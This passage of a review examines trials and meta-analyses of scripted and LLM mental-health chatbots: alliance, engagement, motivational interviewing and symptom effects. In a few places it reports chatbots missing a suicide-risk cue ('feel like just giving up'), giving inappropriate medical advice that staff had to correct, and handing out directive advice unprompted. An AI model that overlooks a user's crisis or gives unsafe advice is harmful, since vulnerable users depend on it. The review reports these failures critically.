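Two weeks later, 13 of 14 outcomes had improved across the two groups, and the groups hardly differed. Relationship satisfaction, for example, had risen by 0.57 points with Amanda and 0.37 with the writing exercise, while the standard deviation of scores was about 4.5. One communication outcome was better with Amanda immediately after the session, which is unsurprising among 14 outcomes, and the difference had gone by the follow-up.

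Amanda's users rated their alliance with it at 4.75 out of 6, but they benefited no more than people whose task gave them nobody to form an alliance with. This counts against a relationship with a chatbot adding much in a single session, though alliance may matter more over several weeks, as Vowels and colleagues point out. Because the study had no untreated group, it is also possible that neither task helped much and that people's problems eased on their own.

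The alliance score is probably somewhat too high. The analysis left out 61 of the 319 people who started the main survey, including some who broke off the conversation with Amanda or could not start it. If 25 of them were Amanda users who would have rated it 3, including them would lower the average from 4.75 to about 4.5.

Users agreed that Amanda's tone was empathetic (4.33 out of 5) and that they felt listened to (4.30). They were less sure that it gave them new insights (3.64), and many found it repetitive (3.15). The researchers coding the transcripts gave Amanda full marks for empathy in every conversation, so their ratings cannot be used to distinguish moving conversations from polite ones.

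Despite its high empathy scores, Amanda asked about safety in only one of the three conversations where the coders judged that a counsellor should have. It did not follow up when a participant said they "feel like just giving up". Vowels and colleagues suggest adding a second AI that monitors only for risk, much as a checker monitors MIBot's replies.

### Therabot and its waiting list

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College trained Therabot on expert-written conversations based on CBT. In their trial, 106 people could use Therabot and 104 were on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that the app prompted people to talk to it for four weeks, after which they could use it without prompts for another four.

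In a randomised comparison, symptoms fell more with Therabot than on a waiting list. There was no scripted chatbot in the comparison, and one might also have reduced symptoms more than waiting did. Participants also knew which group they were in. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* notes that about 27% were receiving other treatment.

Staff also supervised Therabot, reading its replies after it sent them and contacting users to correct bad ones. According to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times over inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. These contacts protected users, but they mean that the trial tested the chatbot together with staff supervision.

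The average alliance score of 3.59 had a standard deviation of 1.27. The Center calls the average similar to scores in traditional outpatient psychotherapy, and Dartmouth's announcement compares it with what patients report about in-person providers. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a 2026 study of a different chatbot, says that users rated Therabot's "empathy, understanding, and trust" as comparable to those of human therapists, although the WAI-SR has no separate score for empathy or trust. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review, calls the same score "moderate", although it is above the 3.45 that several chatbot papers count as high.

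### What it takes to compare 3.59 with a human norm

Suppose the published average for outpatients is 3.60, almost the same as Therabot's. Therabot's average has a margin of error. If about 100 people answered, the standard error is 1.27 ÷ √100, or 0.13, and the 95% interval runs from about 3.34 to 3.84. This interval reflects only chance variation in who took part. Four other differences between the groups could shift the comparison, and the sizes below are invented to show how.

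Therabot's users responded to advertisements on Meta's platforms and agreed to try an AI therapist, while patients at a clinic may have little say in who treats them. If volunteers rate a chatbot 0.2 higher than typical patients would, Therabot's score of 3.59 would fall to 3.39 among typical patients.

Therabot's users spent about six hours with it, and patients in the outpatient sample may have known their therapists for longer. If more time would have raised Therabot's score by 0.1, the score goes back up to 3.49.

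Therapists' average scores usually leave out clients who have dropped out of therapy. If the remaining clients give an average of 3.60, and the quarter who left would have given 2.80, the average for all outpatients would be 0.75 × 3.60 + 0.25 × 2.80, or 3.40.

Some questions do not suit a chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot* describes a trial of Fido, a Polish chatbot whose developers found the goal and task questions less relevant because users set their own goals and tasks during use. If such a mismatch lowers the scores on four of the twelve questions by one point each, the overall score falls by 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. Adding this back would raise Therabot's score to 3.82.

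With these corrections, Therabot scores 0.42 higher than human therapists. But if volunteers' ratings are 0.4 too high instead of 0.2, and the wording makes no difference, Therabot scores 3.29, which is 0.11 lower than human therapists. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable. The two results differ by 0.53, more than the gap in alliance between MI Roby and confrontational Roby, so a match with a published norm is very weak evidence of how Therabot compares with a therapist.

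Therabot's average score also doesn't show how much its users' ratings varied. The standard deviation was 1.27, which is large for a five-point scale. Assuming roughly normal scores, about 20% of users would have rated the alliance below 2.5, compared with about 9% if the standard deviation had been 0.8. A clinic might reasonably prefer a therapist with the same average but fewer low ratings.

In 2022, when the chatbot Wysa still relied mainly on predefined paths, Beatty and colleagues found an average WAI-SR score of 3.64 among users within five days of installing the app. If a score of about 3.6 shows that Therabot's alliance is as good as a therapist's, the same must be true of Wysa's.

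Among other LLM agents, Clare scored higher than Wysa and Ash scored lower. Clare's users averaged 3.76 soon after they started. Users of Ash, an LLM designed for mental health support, averaged 3.38 after one session, according to *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026). The Ash average includes only the 1,284 people who also completed a questionnaire four weeks later, and those who had already left might have rated it lower. These scores don't show that Wysa is better than Ash or worse than Clare, because comparisons between chatbots in different studies have the same problems.

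Comparisons with human counsellors will remain weak until a trial assigns people to either a human or an LLM agent. Jacobson told The Star that he hoped for such a trial (*This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, 2025).

### Weekly alliance with a newer model

In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety to an AI that offered CBT, an AI that offered psychodynamic therapy (which explores unconscious feelings and recurring patterns in relationships) or a waiting list. The two AI groups did not know which therapy they were receiving. Both AIs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released after GPT-4o but has since been superseded. In each, one part of the system planned the treatment and another checked every reply before the user saw it.

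This design is better for measuring alliance than Therabot's or Amanda's because participants rated alliance every week for four weeks and the study compared two conversational agents. Alliance formed early with both agents and then changed little. Hlynsson and colleagues conclude that AI can build an alliance whatever type of therapy it follows.

The finding suggests that an early high score reflects more than first-day enthusiasm. But an average can also stay level because people who feel no alliance stop answering. With about 34 people in each group, a comparison of the two therapies at a single time would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the type of therapy could still make a moderate difference.

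By the end of treatment, neither therapy had reduced social anxiety significantly more than the waiting list, although the psychodynamic version was ahead a month later. As in the Amanda trial, people reported a good relationship with the AI before it had clearly helped them more than the alternative.

Both trials appear to use the same six alliance questions, but Vowels and colleagues scored the answers from 1 to 6 and Hlynsson and colleagues from 0 to 5. Amanda's score of 4.75 would be 3.75 on the Swedish trial's scale.

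### Why people kept using the agents

Limbic Care's trial has the best data on behavioural engagement. It compared the app with PDF workbooks containing the same CBT lessons and exercises. The app also had a chatbot that people could talk to about their problems, and that could guide them through exercises and recommend which to do next. The app's developers assigned 322 people to the app and 218 to the workbooks for six weeks, and later excluded 12 from the workbook group who had found and used the app.

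| Average use | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened, six weeks | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes, six weeks | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Minutes, week 1 | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| Minutes, week 6 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

People spent more time with the app. The researchers paid both groups for filling in weekly surveys, not for using the materials, and encouraged both to use the materials four times a week. Payment and encouragement therefore cannot easily explain the gap in use between the groups, though they may have raised use in both.

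The gap does not show what the LLM contributed. The app was interactive, ran on people's phones and gave them a to-do list, and a scripted app could do all of that. Covering the same material also takes longer in conversation than by reading, so people who spent four times as many minutes did not necessarily get four times as much CBT. Overall, anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

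Novelty probably accounts for some of the use, since time in the app fell by three quarters between the first and last weeks. The app's lead over the workbook shrank from 13.8 minutes a week to 4.7. The developers say the lead grew, which is true only as a ratio, which rose from about 3 to about 10 because almost nobody was still opening the workbook. Over the whole trial, the average person opened the app fewer than ten times, whereas someone following the advice would have opened it 24 times.

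Therabot's figures look more impressive, with an average of 260 messages and 24 days of use. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health gives these as four-week totals, but the maximum was 60 days of use, so they must include the later phase without prompts. Over eight weeks, 24 days is about three a week, with roughly 15 minutes of use on each. Dartmouth quotes Jacobson as saying that people often started conversations themselves, which he sees as a sign of a bond. Starting a conversation is better evidence of interest than replying to a notification, but people also open useful apps without feeling a bond with them.

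Users of the rules-based version of Woebot were active on 9 of 14 days (64%), compared with about 43% of days for Therabot. This difference does not show that scripts are more engaging, because the conditions of a trial can easily matter more than the technology. Woebot's participants had committed to two weeks of use, whereas Therabot's had access for eight weeks and received no prompts for the last four.

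Studies with less outside encouragement report lower engagement. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* followed people who had found Clare through advertisements. Of the 348 who used it, 53 met the criteria for continued use and completed questionnaires at four weeks, and 21 did so at eight weeks. Some of the others may have kept using Clare and ignored the questionnaires, but calls and messages also peaked in the first week. Alliance rose by 0.20 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42) among the 53, who were the people most likely to have liked Clare in the first place.

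In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), only 17 of the 44 people assigned to an LLM therapy app completed all nine sessions in three weeks, and the researchers counted a session as soon as someone started it. They emailed participants twice a week but did not pay them. A second group, which used ChatGPT, had a completion rate of 62%, but the two rates are not comparable because people in that group reported their own sessions.

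The MIBot and Amanda studies provide little evidence about engagement because participants were paid to complete a single conversation. Hlynsson and colleagues encrypted all messages on users' phones, which protected users' privacy but left no record of how much people used the AI.

A trial could separate these influences by randomly assigning people to an LLM or a scripted agent, and within each group to daily prompts or none. Therabot's design partly separated them by stopping prompts after four weeks, but novelty was wearing off at the same time, so either could have caused a fall in use at that point. Stopping the prompts after two weeks for a random half of users would show how much their use depended on reminders.

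## What pooled trials show about symptoms

Few experiments compare scripted and LLM agents directly, so some researchers have compared them indirectly by pooling trials that tested each kind against a control such as a waiting list. These meta-analyses cover symptoms of depression and anxiety rather than engagement, empathy or alliance. They provide reasonable evidence that chatbots as a group reduce depression slightly, but almost no evidence that LLM chatbots do this better or worse than scripted ones.

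The effects below are standardised mean differences. A positive value means symptoms improved more with the chatbot than in the control group (some of the reviews use the opposite sign).

### Nine rule-based studies and six LLM studies

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies published since 2020, 13 of them randomised. Nine tested rule-based chatbots and six tested LLM chatbots, but not all measured both outcomes.

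| Outcome | Rule-based studies | Effect (95% interval) | LLM studies | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 8 | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 3 | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) |
| Anxiety | 8 | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 5 | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

Only the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression was significant (g = 0.266, p = 0.04). The estimates for LLM chatbots were larger but very imprecise, so this result does not show that rule-based chatbots work and LLMs don't. When Du and colleagues compared the two kinds of chatbot, the estimates favoured LLMs by 0.10 for depression (95% interval −0.57 to 0.75) and 0.53 for anxiety (−0.26 to 1.31). Neither difference was significant. The review goes too far in describing them as not "practically significant", because both intervals include differences more than twice as large as the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression.

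The LLM interval for depression is so wide mainly because three studies are too few to estimate well how much results vary between studies, and the statistical method widens the interval to account for this. The p-value of 0.17 implies a standard error of only about 0.15. With many studies, the same standard error would have given an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so a few more trials could easily make the result significant.

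More trials would not fix the choice of studies, though. Two of the five LLM studies on anxiety prepared patients for surgery, and a third supported breastfeeding mothers. The rule-based group is mostly products built for mental health, such as Woebot, Wysa and Tess. The anxiety comparison therefore partly compares answering a patient's questions about an operation with treating a long-standing problem. The LLM results also varied widely, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.57 between the studies' true effects, so the average of 0.71 is a poor guide to the effect of any particular chatbot.

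Four of the five authors work for a Beijing technology company that helped fund the review. They state that the sponsors had no role in the analysis, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that the company's employees did the analysis.

### An earlier advantage for generative chatbots

The best-known result in favour of generative chatbots comes from an older paper, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 15 randomised trials with 1,744 participants. Generative chatbots reduced psychological distress by 1.24 standard deviations and retrieval-based ones by 0.52, a significant difference (p = 0.019).

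The review's search ended in May 2023, and only four of its randomised trials tested a generative chatbot. Elomia used GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. Emohaa used an unspecified GPT model, Replika used an older type of neural network called an LSTM, and the review lists XiaoE's technology only as language processing and deep learning. The result is therefore weak evidence about current LLMs.

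With four trials, one unusual result can also have a large influence. Leaving out the Elomia trial, which had 82 participants, lowered the pooled effect of all chatbots from 0.70 to 0.56. Li and colleagues found that one other trial, of ChemoFreeBot, had a similar influence. They suggest that the response technology may matter because both chatbots were generative, but their table lists ChemoFreeBot as retrieval-based.

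The effect varied more with participants' health than with the technology. It was 1.07 among people with a diagnosis or symptoms and 0.11 among everyone else. About half the trials of each technology recruited such people, so this does not obviously explain the advantage of generative chatbots. But a difference in recruitment could greatly distort such a comparison.

### Generative chatbots on their own

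Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, cite the 2023 review by Li's team as showing that generative chatbots reduce depressive symptoms more than retrieval-based and rule-based ones do. But the 2023 review compared effects on overall distress, and it compared generative chatbots only with retrieval-based ones. For rule-based chatbots, Li's team only set their result beside another team's review.

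Zhang and colleagues pooled 14 randomised trials of generative and hybrid chatbots and found an average effect of 0.30 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.59). The effect was 0.49 for depression (0.03 to 0.96) and 0.43 for anxiety (−0.18 to 1.03). The prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects in new, similar settings, runs from −0.85 to 1.67, so a developer could not be sure that a new chatbot would help.

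This review cannot show whether generative chatbots are better than scripted ones, because it excluded every trial whose control group also used a chatbot. That rule makes sense for measuring the total effect of a chatbot, but it removes trials such as the comparison of Woebot with and without generated replies. Five of the 14 included trials also had a high risk of bias, and none had a low risk. The stated sample of 6,314 probably counts some people more than once, because all 26 studies in the wider review had only 5,469 participants.

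Three reviews from 2026 looked at chatbots based on CBT. Hang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, found an effect on depression of 0.36. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found one of 0.40. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, found one of 0.55 across 29 trials but rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low. The effects on anxiety were smaller, at 0.18, 0.03 and 0.26 respectively, and the effect of 0.18 was no longer significant after a correction for unpublished studies.

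The reviews therefore broadly agree on a small to moderate benefit for depression, but they share many trials, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. They also don't help to compare retrieval-based chatbots with generative ones. Thirteen of the 15 trials in Hang's review used retrieval-based chatbots, which left too few generative ones.

### The same chatbots in different categories

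The reviews also disagree about which chatbots are generative. XiaoE and Emohaa, two Chinese chatbots, appear in four of them:

| Review | XiaoE | Emohaa |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Generative | Generative |
| Du and colleagues | Rule-based | Rule-based |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generative | Hybrid |
| Hang and colleagues | Retrieval-based and generative | Generative |

Du must have classed XiaoE and Emohaa as rule-based, because the three LLM studies on depression tested Therabot, a ChatGPT programme for older adults and a Hong Kong chatbot. Emohaa is hard to classify because it combined one bot for CBT exercises with another for emotional support. But the choice matters with so few trials, since moving both to the LLM group would change Du's count for depression from eight rule-based and three LLM studies to six and five.

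### How a waiting list can make an LLM look better

Even if everyone agreed on the categories, the trials would still differ in other ways. Suppose that LLM and scripted chatbots are equally good, and that users of either improve by 5 points on a depression questionnaire. People on a waiting list improve by 2 points without help, and people who read a self-help book improve by 4. The standard deviation is 5 points in every group. If all the LLM trials happen to use waiting lists and all the trials of scripted chatbots use books, the pooled results look like this:

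| Trials | Chatbot users improve by | Controls improve by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM against waiting list | 5 | 2 | (5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.6 |
| Scripted against book | 5 | 4 | (5 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.2 |

The LLM agents' apparent lead of 0.4 comes entirely from the difference in control groups. Swapping the controls would put the rule-based agents ahead by the same amount. Adding a hundred more trials of each kind would make the false result more precise without correcting it. Randomisation within each trial doesn't solve this problem, because nobody randomly assigned the trials to a technology.

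A single trial that assigns people to an LLM, a scripted chatbot or a waiting list avoids this problem because both chatbots share a control group. Kuta and colleagues compared two chatbots with the same assessment-only group, but both chatbots were LLM-based.

Treatment length can distort comparisons in the same way. In Du's review, rule-based chatbots had an effect size of 0.04 for depression in programmes shorter than four weeks and 0.38 in those of four to eight weeks. A technology tested mostly in short trials could therefore look less effective than it is.

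Real control groups do not always follow the pattern in the example, which makes the bias hard to correct. Three of Du's five LLM studies on anxiety used care from nurses or doctors as the control, whereas most of the rule-based studies used no treatment or reading material. This should have put the LLMs at a disadvantage, yet their effect against human care was 0.95. The interval runs from −2.22 to 4.12, so this does not show that chatbots beat professionals. In addition, much of the human care was education before an operation rather than psychotherapy.

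Hang and colleagues likewise found the largest effect against active controls (0.49), a smaller one against information alone (0.38) and the smallest against waiting lists or assessment only (0.20), though these differences were not significant. Two of the four trials with active controls help to explain this odd order. They tested XiaoE and XiaoNan, another Chinese chatbot, which were the only chatbots in the review to combine text with other media, and their pooled effect was 0.82. Both chatbots ran on a messaging platform, neither taught users about their condition, and both trials recruited young people with symptoms of depression.

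The review reports that chatbots work better when they use several media and when they leave out such teaching. But these two trials contribute to both findings, and any other feature they share could explain the results. Hang and colleagues rightly describe the finding about media as preliminary. A comparison of six LLM studies with nine rule-based ones has the same weakness.

### Do alliance and engagement explain the effects?

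None of these reviews shows that alliance, empathy or engagement explains why symptoms improved. Li and colleagues looked for studies that tested what produces the benefits of chatbots and found none. Three studies examined whether heavier users improved more, and their results were mixed.

Zhang and colleagues compared chatbots mainly for social or emotional support with those that helped people complete a task. The social chatbots had an effect about 0.8 larger. They suggest that social chatbots build a stronger therapeutic alliance, which is possible, but nobody compared alliance scores. The 14 trials included chatbots for practising spoken English and for explaining knee surgery, which presumably counted as task-oriented, so the social chatbots may simply have been better suited to reducing distress.

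In *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had reviewers rate the chatbots in 11 trials from 1 to 5 on six features, including emotional responsiveness and frequency of interaction. More people completed the programme in trials of chatbots that scored high on emotional responsiveness, feedback or frequency of interaction. The ratings were less consistently linked to symptoms. Of the reviews, this one comes closest to testing empathy or engagement, but the ratings were based on published descriptions, which may not match what users felt.

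(The same review prints p = 0.01 for its overall effect on depression of 0.46, but calls the effect non-significant. The 95% interval of −0.10 to 1.02 supports the wording rather than the p-value.)

Du and colleagues state that LLMs build a stronger alliance and keep users through "internal motivation", but they tested neither claim. They support the second claim with a dropout rate of 12% in the LLM studies, compared with 15% overall. Health care staff delivered the programme directly in three of the six LLM studies, which could easily account for such a small difference. Gong and colleagues wanted to pool results on engagement and acceptability but could only summarise them in words, because the trials measured them in too many ways.

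Symptom effects are also a poor substitute for measuring the relationship. Users may learn a useful exercise from a chatbot they find cold, and their symptoms may improve no more with one they find understanding than with a worksheet. Even an improvement in alliance would be hard to detect from symptoms. If an LLM raised alliance by half a standard deviation, and the correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome in human psychotherapy were entirely causal and applied to chatbots, symptoms would improve by an extra 0.5 × 0.278, or about 0.14 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

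## How far results from scripted agents carry over to LLM agents

Nearly all the randomised evidence on motivational interviewing (MI) in chatbots comes from chatbots without an LLM. *New Doc on the Block*, a review by Karve, Calpey and colleagues, covers studies from January 2018 to February 2025 in which an AI system practised MI with users. Of the 15 studies found, nine tested rule-based chatbots and four LLM-based systems. Only three were randomised trials: the two Roby experiments and Leeuwis and He's comparison of MI with confrontation. Designers of LLM counsellors therefore have to decide how much of the older evidence still applies.

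Users in the Roby experiments clearly preferred MI only when the alternative was confrontational. This probably carries over to LLM agents as a dislike of pressure, but LLM users don't always prefer the agent that follows MI most closely. Motivation to quit rose after Roby conversations in every style. It also tends to rise after talking to an LLM, though nobody has shown that the conversation causes the rise. Alliance in the Roby experiments grew through agreement on goals and tasks while the bond stayed flat, and there is hardly any evidence on whether goals and tasks also come before bond with an LLM.

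### Whether users still react to style

The preference for MI can carry over to LLM agents only if the LLM keeps to the style in its instructions, users notice that style, and they still prefer MI.

LLMs can adopt a manner that people notice. In *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people read a conversation with an agreeable or a disagreeable chatbot and rated its agreeableness. The agreeable chatbot averaged 5.00 and the disagreeable one 2.38, a gap of about 2.2 standard deviations. This is more than twice the gap in perceived MI style between the two Roby versions of 2024. Readers also preferred the agreeable chatbot as a teammate, but only by about half a standard deviation. The conversations weren't counselling, and reading a rude reply to someone else is different from receiving one.

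Searches of preprints and medical journals found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which users talked either to an LLM told to follow MI or to one told to break MI's rules. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a directive counsellor, but only to give their raters some confrontational replies to code, and no clients talked to it.

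*Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) comes closest. Zeng and Nakano recruited 192 people online and divided them equally among four GPT-4o counsellors. Each person typed at least 20 messages, either about diet or about anything they wanted to change. All four counsellors were meant to practise motivational interviewing (MI), but they had different amounts of guidance. One had only excerpts from MI conversations to imitate. Another followed rules that a program had learned from MI sessions. Zeng and Nakano's own version kept notes on the user's goals, problems and plans, and chose a strategy before each reply. The fourth kept the notes but chose no strategy, and the published comparison of users' ratings leaves it out.

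Four trained annotators coded the counsellors' sentences. The figures for change talk below are averages across the two kinds of topic.

| Measure | Examples only | Learned rules | Planned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that break MI rules | 9.8% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Sentences that are questions | 6% | 15% | 45% |
| Sentences that are questions or reflections | 12% | 42% | 87% |
| Change talk per session | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
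| Change talk that did not follow advice | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

The version that planned its strategy followed MI most closely and drew out the most change talk. Yet users reported the highest motivation with the version that had only examples, and they also rated it as offering more practical solutions. Zeng and Nakano call this overreliance, meaning that people relied on advice instead of thinking for themselves. They cite earlier research in which people disliked systems that made them think harder, even though those systems reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations.

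The experiment did not test that, though it may be right. To test it, researchers would have to include some bad advice and see who followed it, or check weeks later whether the motivated users had changed anything. Users may simply have found the advice useful. The most adherent version also had an obvious weakness, because nearly half its sentences were questions and it made slightly less than one reflection per question. Twenty rounds of that could feel like an interrogation even if the agent followed every rule.

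*Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM given MI instructions with the same LLM without them, which is the comparison the designer of an LLM counsellor most needs. Both versions used Llama 3 8B, a small open model. One had a plain prompt, while the other, CounselLLM, had a counsellor's persona, example replies and dietary guidelines. The 24 participants intended to improve their diet within six months but not within the next 30 days. They talked to each version for about ten minutes, in varying order.

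Intention to change immediately, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose after both conversations but clearly more after CounselLLM (F(1, 22) = 23.43, p < 0.001). The average difference between a person's two gains was large, at about one standard deviation of those differences (the square root of F divided by the square root of the number of people, or 4.84 ÷ √23).

Part of this advantage may have little to do with MI. Participants complained that the plain version wrote long, technical paragraphs and asked too few follow-up questions, so CounselLLM may have been easier to talk to. Researchers also watched the conversations over a shared screen, which could have encouraged people to sound persuaded. Bak and colleagues' questionnaire about support and ease of use covered only CounselLLM, so the experiment cannot show whether MI raises engagement, perceived empathy or alliance.

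The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether MI makes people more motivated, but their counsellors gave different amounts of advice. CounselLLM made personal recommendations and broke large goals into small steps, whereas the strictest counsellor in the other experiment offered almost no advice. Both results fit a preference for an agent that listens and then helps, as do complaints from Aimi's users about too little advice. Users liked the confrontational Roby less even though it gave plenty of advice, so how an agent gives advice probably matters more than whether it gives any.

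### What an LLM does without MI instructions

When motivational interviewing (MI) is removed from an LLM's prompt, the model still has the manner it acquired in training, which is usually warm and somewhat prone to telling users what to do, whereas a script without MI is a polite questionnaire.

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues wrote messages from two fictional clients and sent them to 17 licensed therapists and, in May 2024, to general-purpose chatbots. The researchers then coded both sets of replies.

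| Average across the two scenarios | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Affirmations | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words | 393 | 1,415 |

Although the chatbots wrote more than three times as much, they asked clients to say more only half as often. Their affirmations fit motivational interviewing (MI), but their unrequested advice broke its rules. The therapists who read the transcripts recognised validation and reassurance as elements of good therapy but objected that the chatbots gave directive advice before asking enough questions.

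A default LLM used as the non-adherent condition would therefore differ from the non-adherent agents in both Roby experiments. Neutral Roby was flat and confrontational Roby applied pressure, but a default LLM breaks the rules of MI in a friendly way. A rater coding the transcripts would probably see a wide gap between the default LLM and an MI version, while users might report nearly the same empathy from both. An experimenter could easily conclude that MI makes no difference to users, overlooking that the default LLM already had most of the MI version's warmth.

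Default warmth does not always come across as empathy, though. *MATE* (2025) identifies a formulaic tone and generic validation as common failures in LLM replies. An MI prompt might help with both, because a good reflection has to refer to something the person said. Some people may not want much warmth. Li and colleagues asked 106 people interested in their exercise study whether they would prefer an empathetic or a direct coach. The answers varied widely but leaned towards direct.

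### Therapeutic chatbots against general ones

One contrast exists on both technologies, because two trials compared a chatbot built for therapy with one built for general use.

The earlier trial, by a different team from Roby's, tested XiaoE, a chatbot built on the Rasa platform with content from a panel of psychologists. In late 2021, He, Yang and colleagues randomly assigned 148 Chinese students to spend a week using XiaoE, reading an e-book about depression, or chatting with Xiaoai, a chatbot for small talk (*Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms*, 2022). The researchers gave Xiaoai's users a topic each day to match XiaoE's lessons, such as how self-esteem affects mood. Depression scores were lower with XiaoE than with either alternative, both after the week and a month after enrolment.

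Alliance also differed across the three groups (F(2, 145) = 3.41, p = 0.04). But one group had only read an e-book, and their ratings of their working relationship with it are hard to interpret. Low scores from this group could have produced the significant result even if XiaoE and Xiaoai scored the same. The test alone therefore doesn't show that users form a stronger alliance with a therapeutic chatbot than with a general one.

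The 2026 feasibility trial by Kuta and colleagues compared ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4o, with an LLM app for solution-focused therapy, a brief method that concentrates on small next steps. After three weeks, the two groups differed by no more than 0.13 standard deviations on any measure of depression, anxiety or well-being. With groups of 44 and 60 people, the margin of error is roughly 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so either chatbot could still be moderately better. The trial did not measure alliance or perceived empathy.

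The trials differ in too many other ways, including country, symptoms, and length and type of therapy, to establish that the therapeutic advantage disappeared when LLMs arrived. But the change in the general chatbot is a plausible part of the explanation. A small-talk program in 2021 had little to offer someone with depression. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of writing about therapy, and Kuta's participants were told to use it as if they were talking to an AI therapist, so the "general" condition had become a second therapy condition.

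Similar average improvement also doesn't show that the two kinds of agent are equally safe. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and a trial as small as theirs would seldom include a crisis. Scholich and colleagues judged general-purpose chatbots unsuitable for mental health conversations largely because of how they handled a client with suicidal thoughts.

### Motivation after a conversation

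Motivation rose after conversations with both of Bak's LLMs, with Sun and colleagues' exercise chatbots and with MIBot, as it had with every version of Roby. The pattern looks robust, but neither these studies nor the Roby experiments included a group that answered the motivation questions without talking to a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the rise the chatbots caused.

Unlike Roby, an LLM can also rewrite a person's goal. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which LLM support made goals more specific but could reduce people's commitment to them and their intention to act immediately. The chatbot's social presence seemed to strengthen commitment, but stronger opposing effects outweighed this. One explanation in the paper is that the more elaborate chatbot reduced people's sense of autonomy. Suppose our smoker says "I'd like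 to cut down a bit" and the chatbot turns this into "no more than six cigarettes a day by 1 March, starting with the one after lunch". The plan is more specific, but it may no longer feel like the smoker's own. MI counsellors try to avoid this by having the client propose the plan, so the rise in motivation is more likely to carry over to an LLM that does the same.

The six-week exercise study also provides some evidence about what happens after the first conversation. Li and colleagues report that people's intention to follow the coach's advice improved faster with the most empathetic coach than with the one told to avoid empathy, by 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale (p = 0.031). They also report a decline of 0.09 points a day, which is presumably a misprint for 0.009, since it would add up to nearly four points over six weeks. If so, intention fell slightly with the unempathetic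 coach and stayed about level with the empathetic one. It began above 4, so it had little room to rise. With 13 people and many comparisons, this is only weak evidence that warmth helps to preserve motivation.

### Goals, tasks and bond

Goal and task scores rose early with Roby, which designers could take to mean that people naturally agree with a chatbot on what to do before they feel close to it.

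Even scripted agents don't follow that order consistently. Within five days, Woebot's users rated bond highest and tasks lowest. The Roby result probably reflects the content of the two sessions, so it would carry over to an LLM that covered the same material in the same order.

Without a script, an LLM agent might well reverse the pattern and earn a good bond score but a poor task score. It can say something appreciative in its first reply, which encourages early agreement with the bond items, but it may never propose a task. *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling* (Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 counsellor that shows how this could happen. MI experts who played its clients said that it built a relationship and that they felt heard, but also that it tended to end the conversation as soon as the client accepted some small change, without helping to plan it.

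The existing LLM trials cannot settle the question. The trial of Woebot with generated replies measured only bond, and the Swedish social anxiety trial found that overall alliance formed early and then stayed level. Li and colleagues found that ratings of their coaches' empathy rose by about 0.24 points a week whichever version people were using, though the increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). This suggests the relationship with an LLM can grow over time, but 16 of the 33 people who began the study dropped out before trying all three coaches, and those who stayed may have been those who were warming to the coaches. Researchers could learn much more by giving users the goal, task and bond items after every session and publishing the three averages separately.

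### Why every LLM conversation needs coding

Researchers can check whether a script follows motivational interviewing once, before anyone uses it. An LLM writes a new conversation for every user, so they have to check the actual conversations. Only six of the 15 studies that Karve and colleagues reviewed used a structured method to assess fidelity to motivational interviewing.
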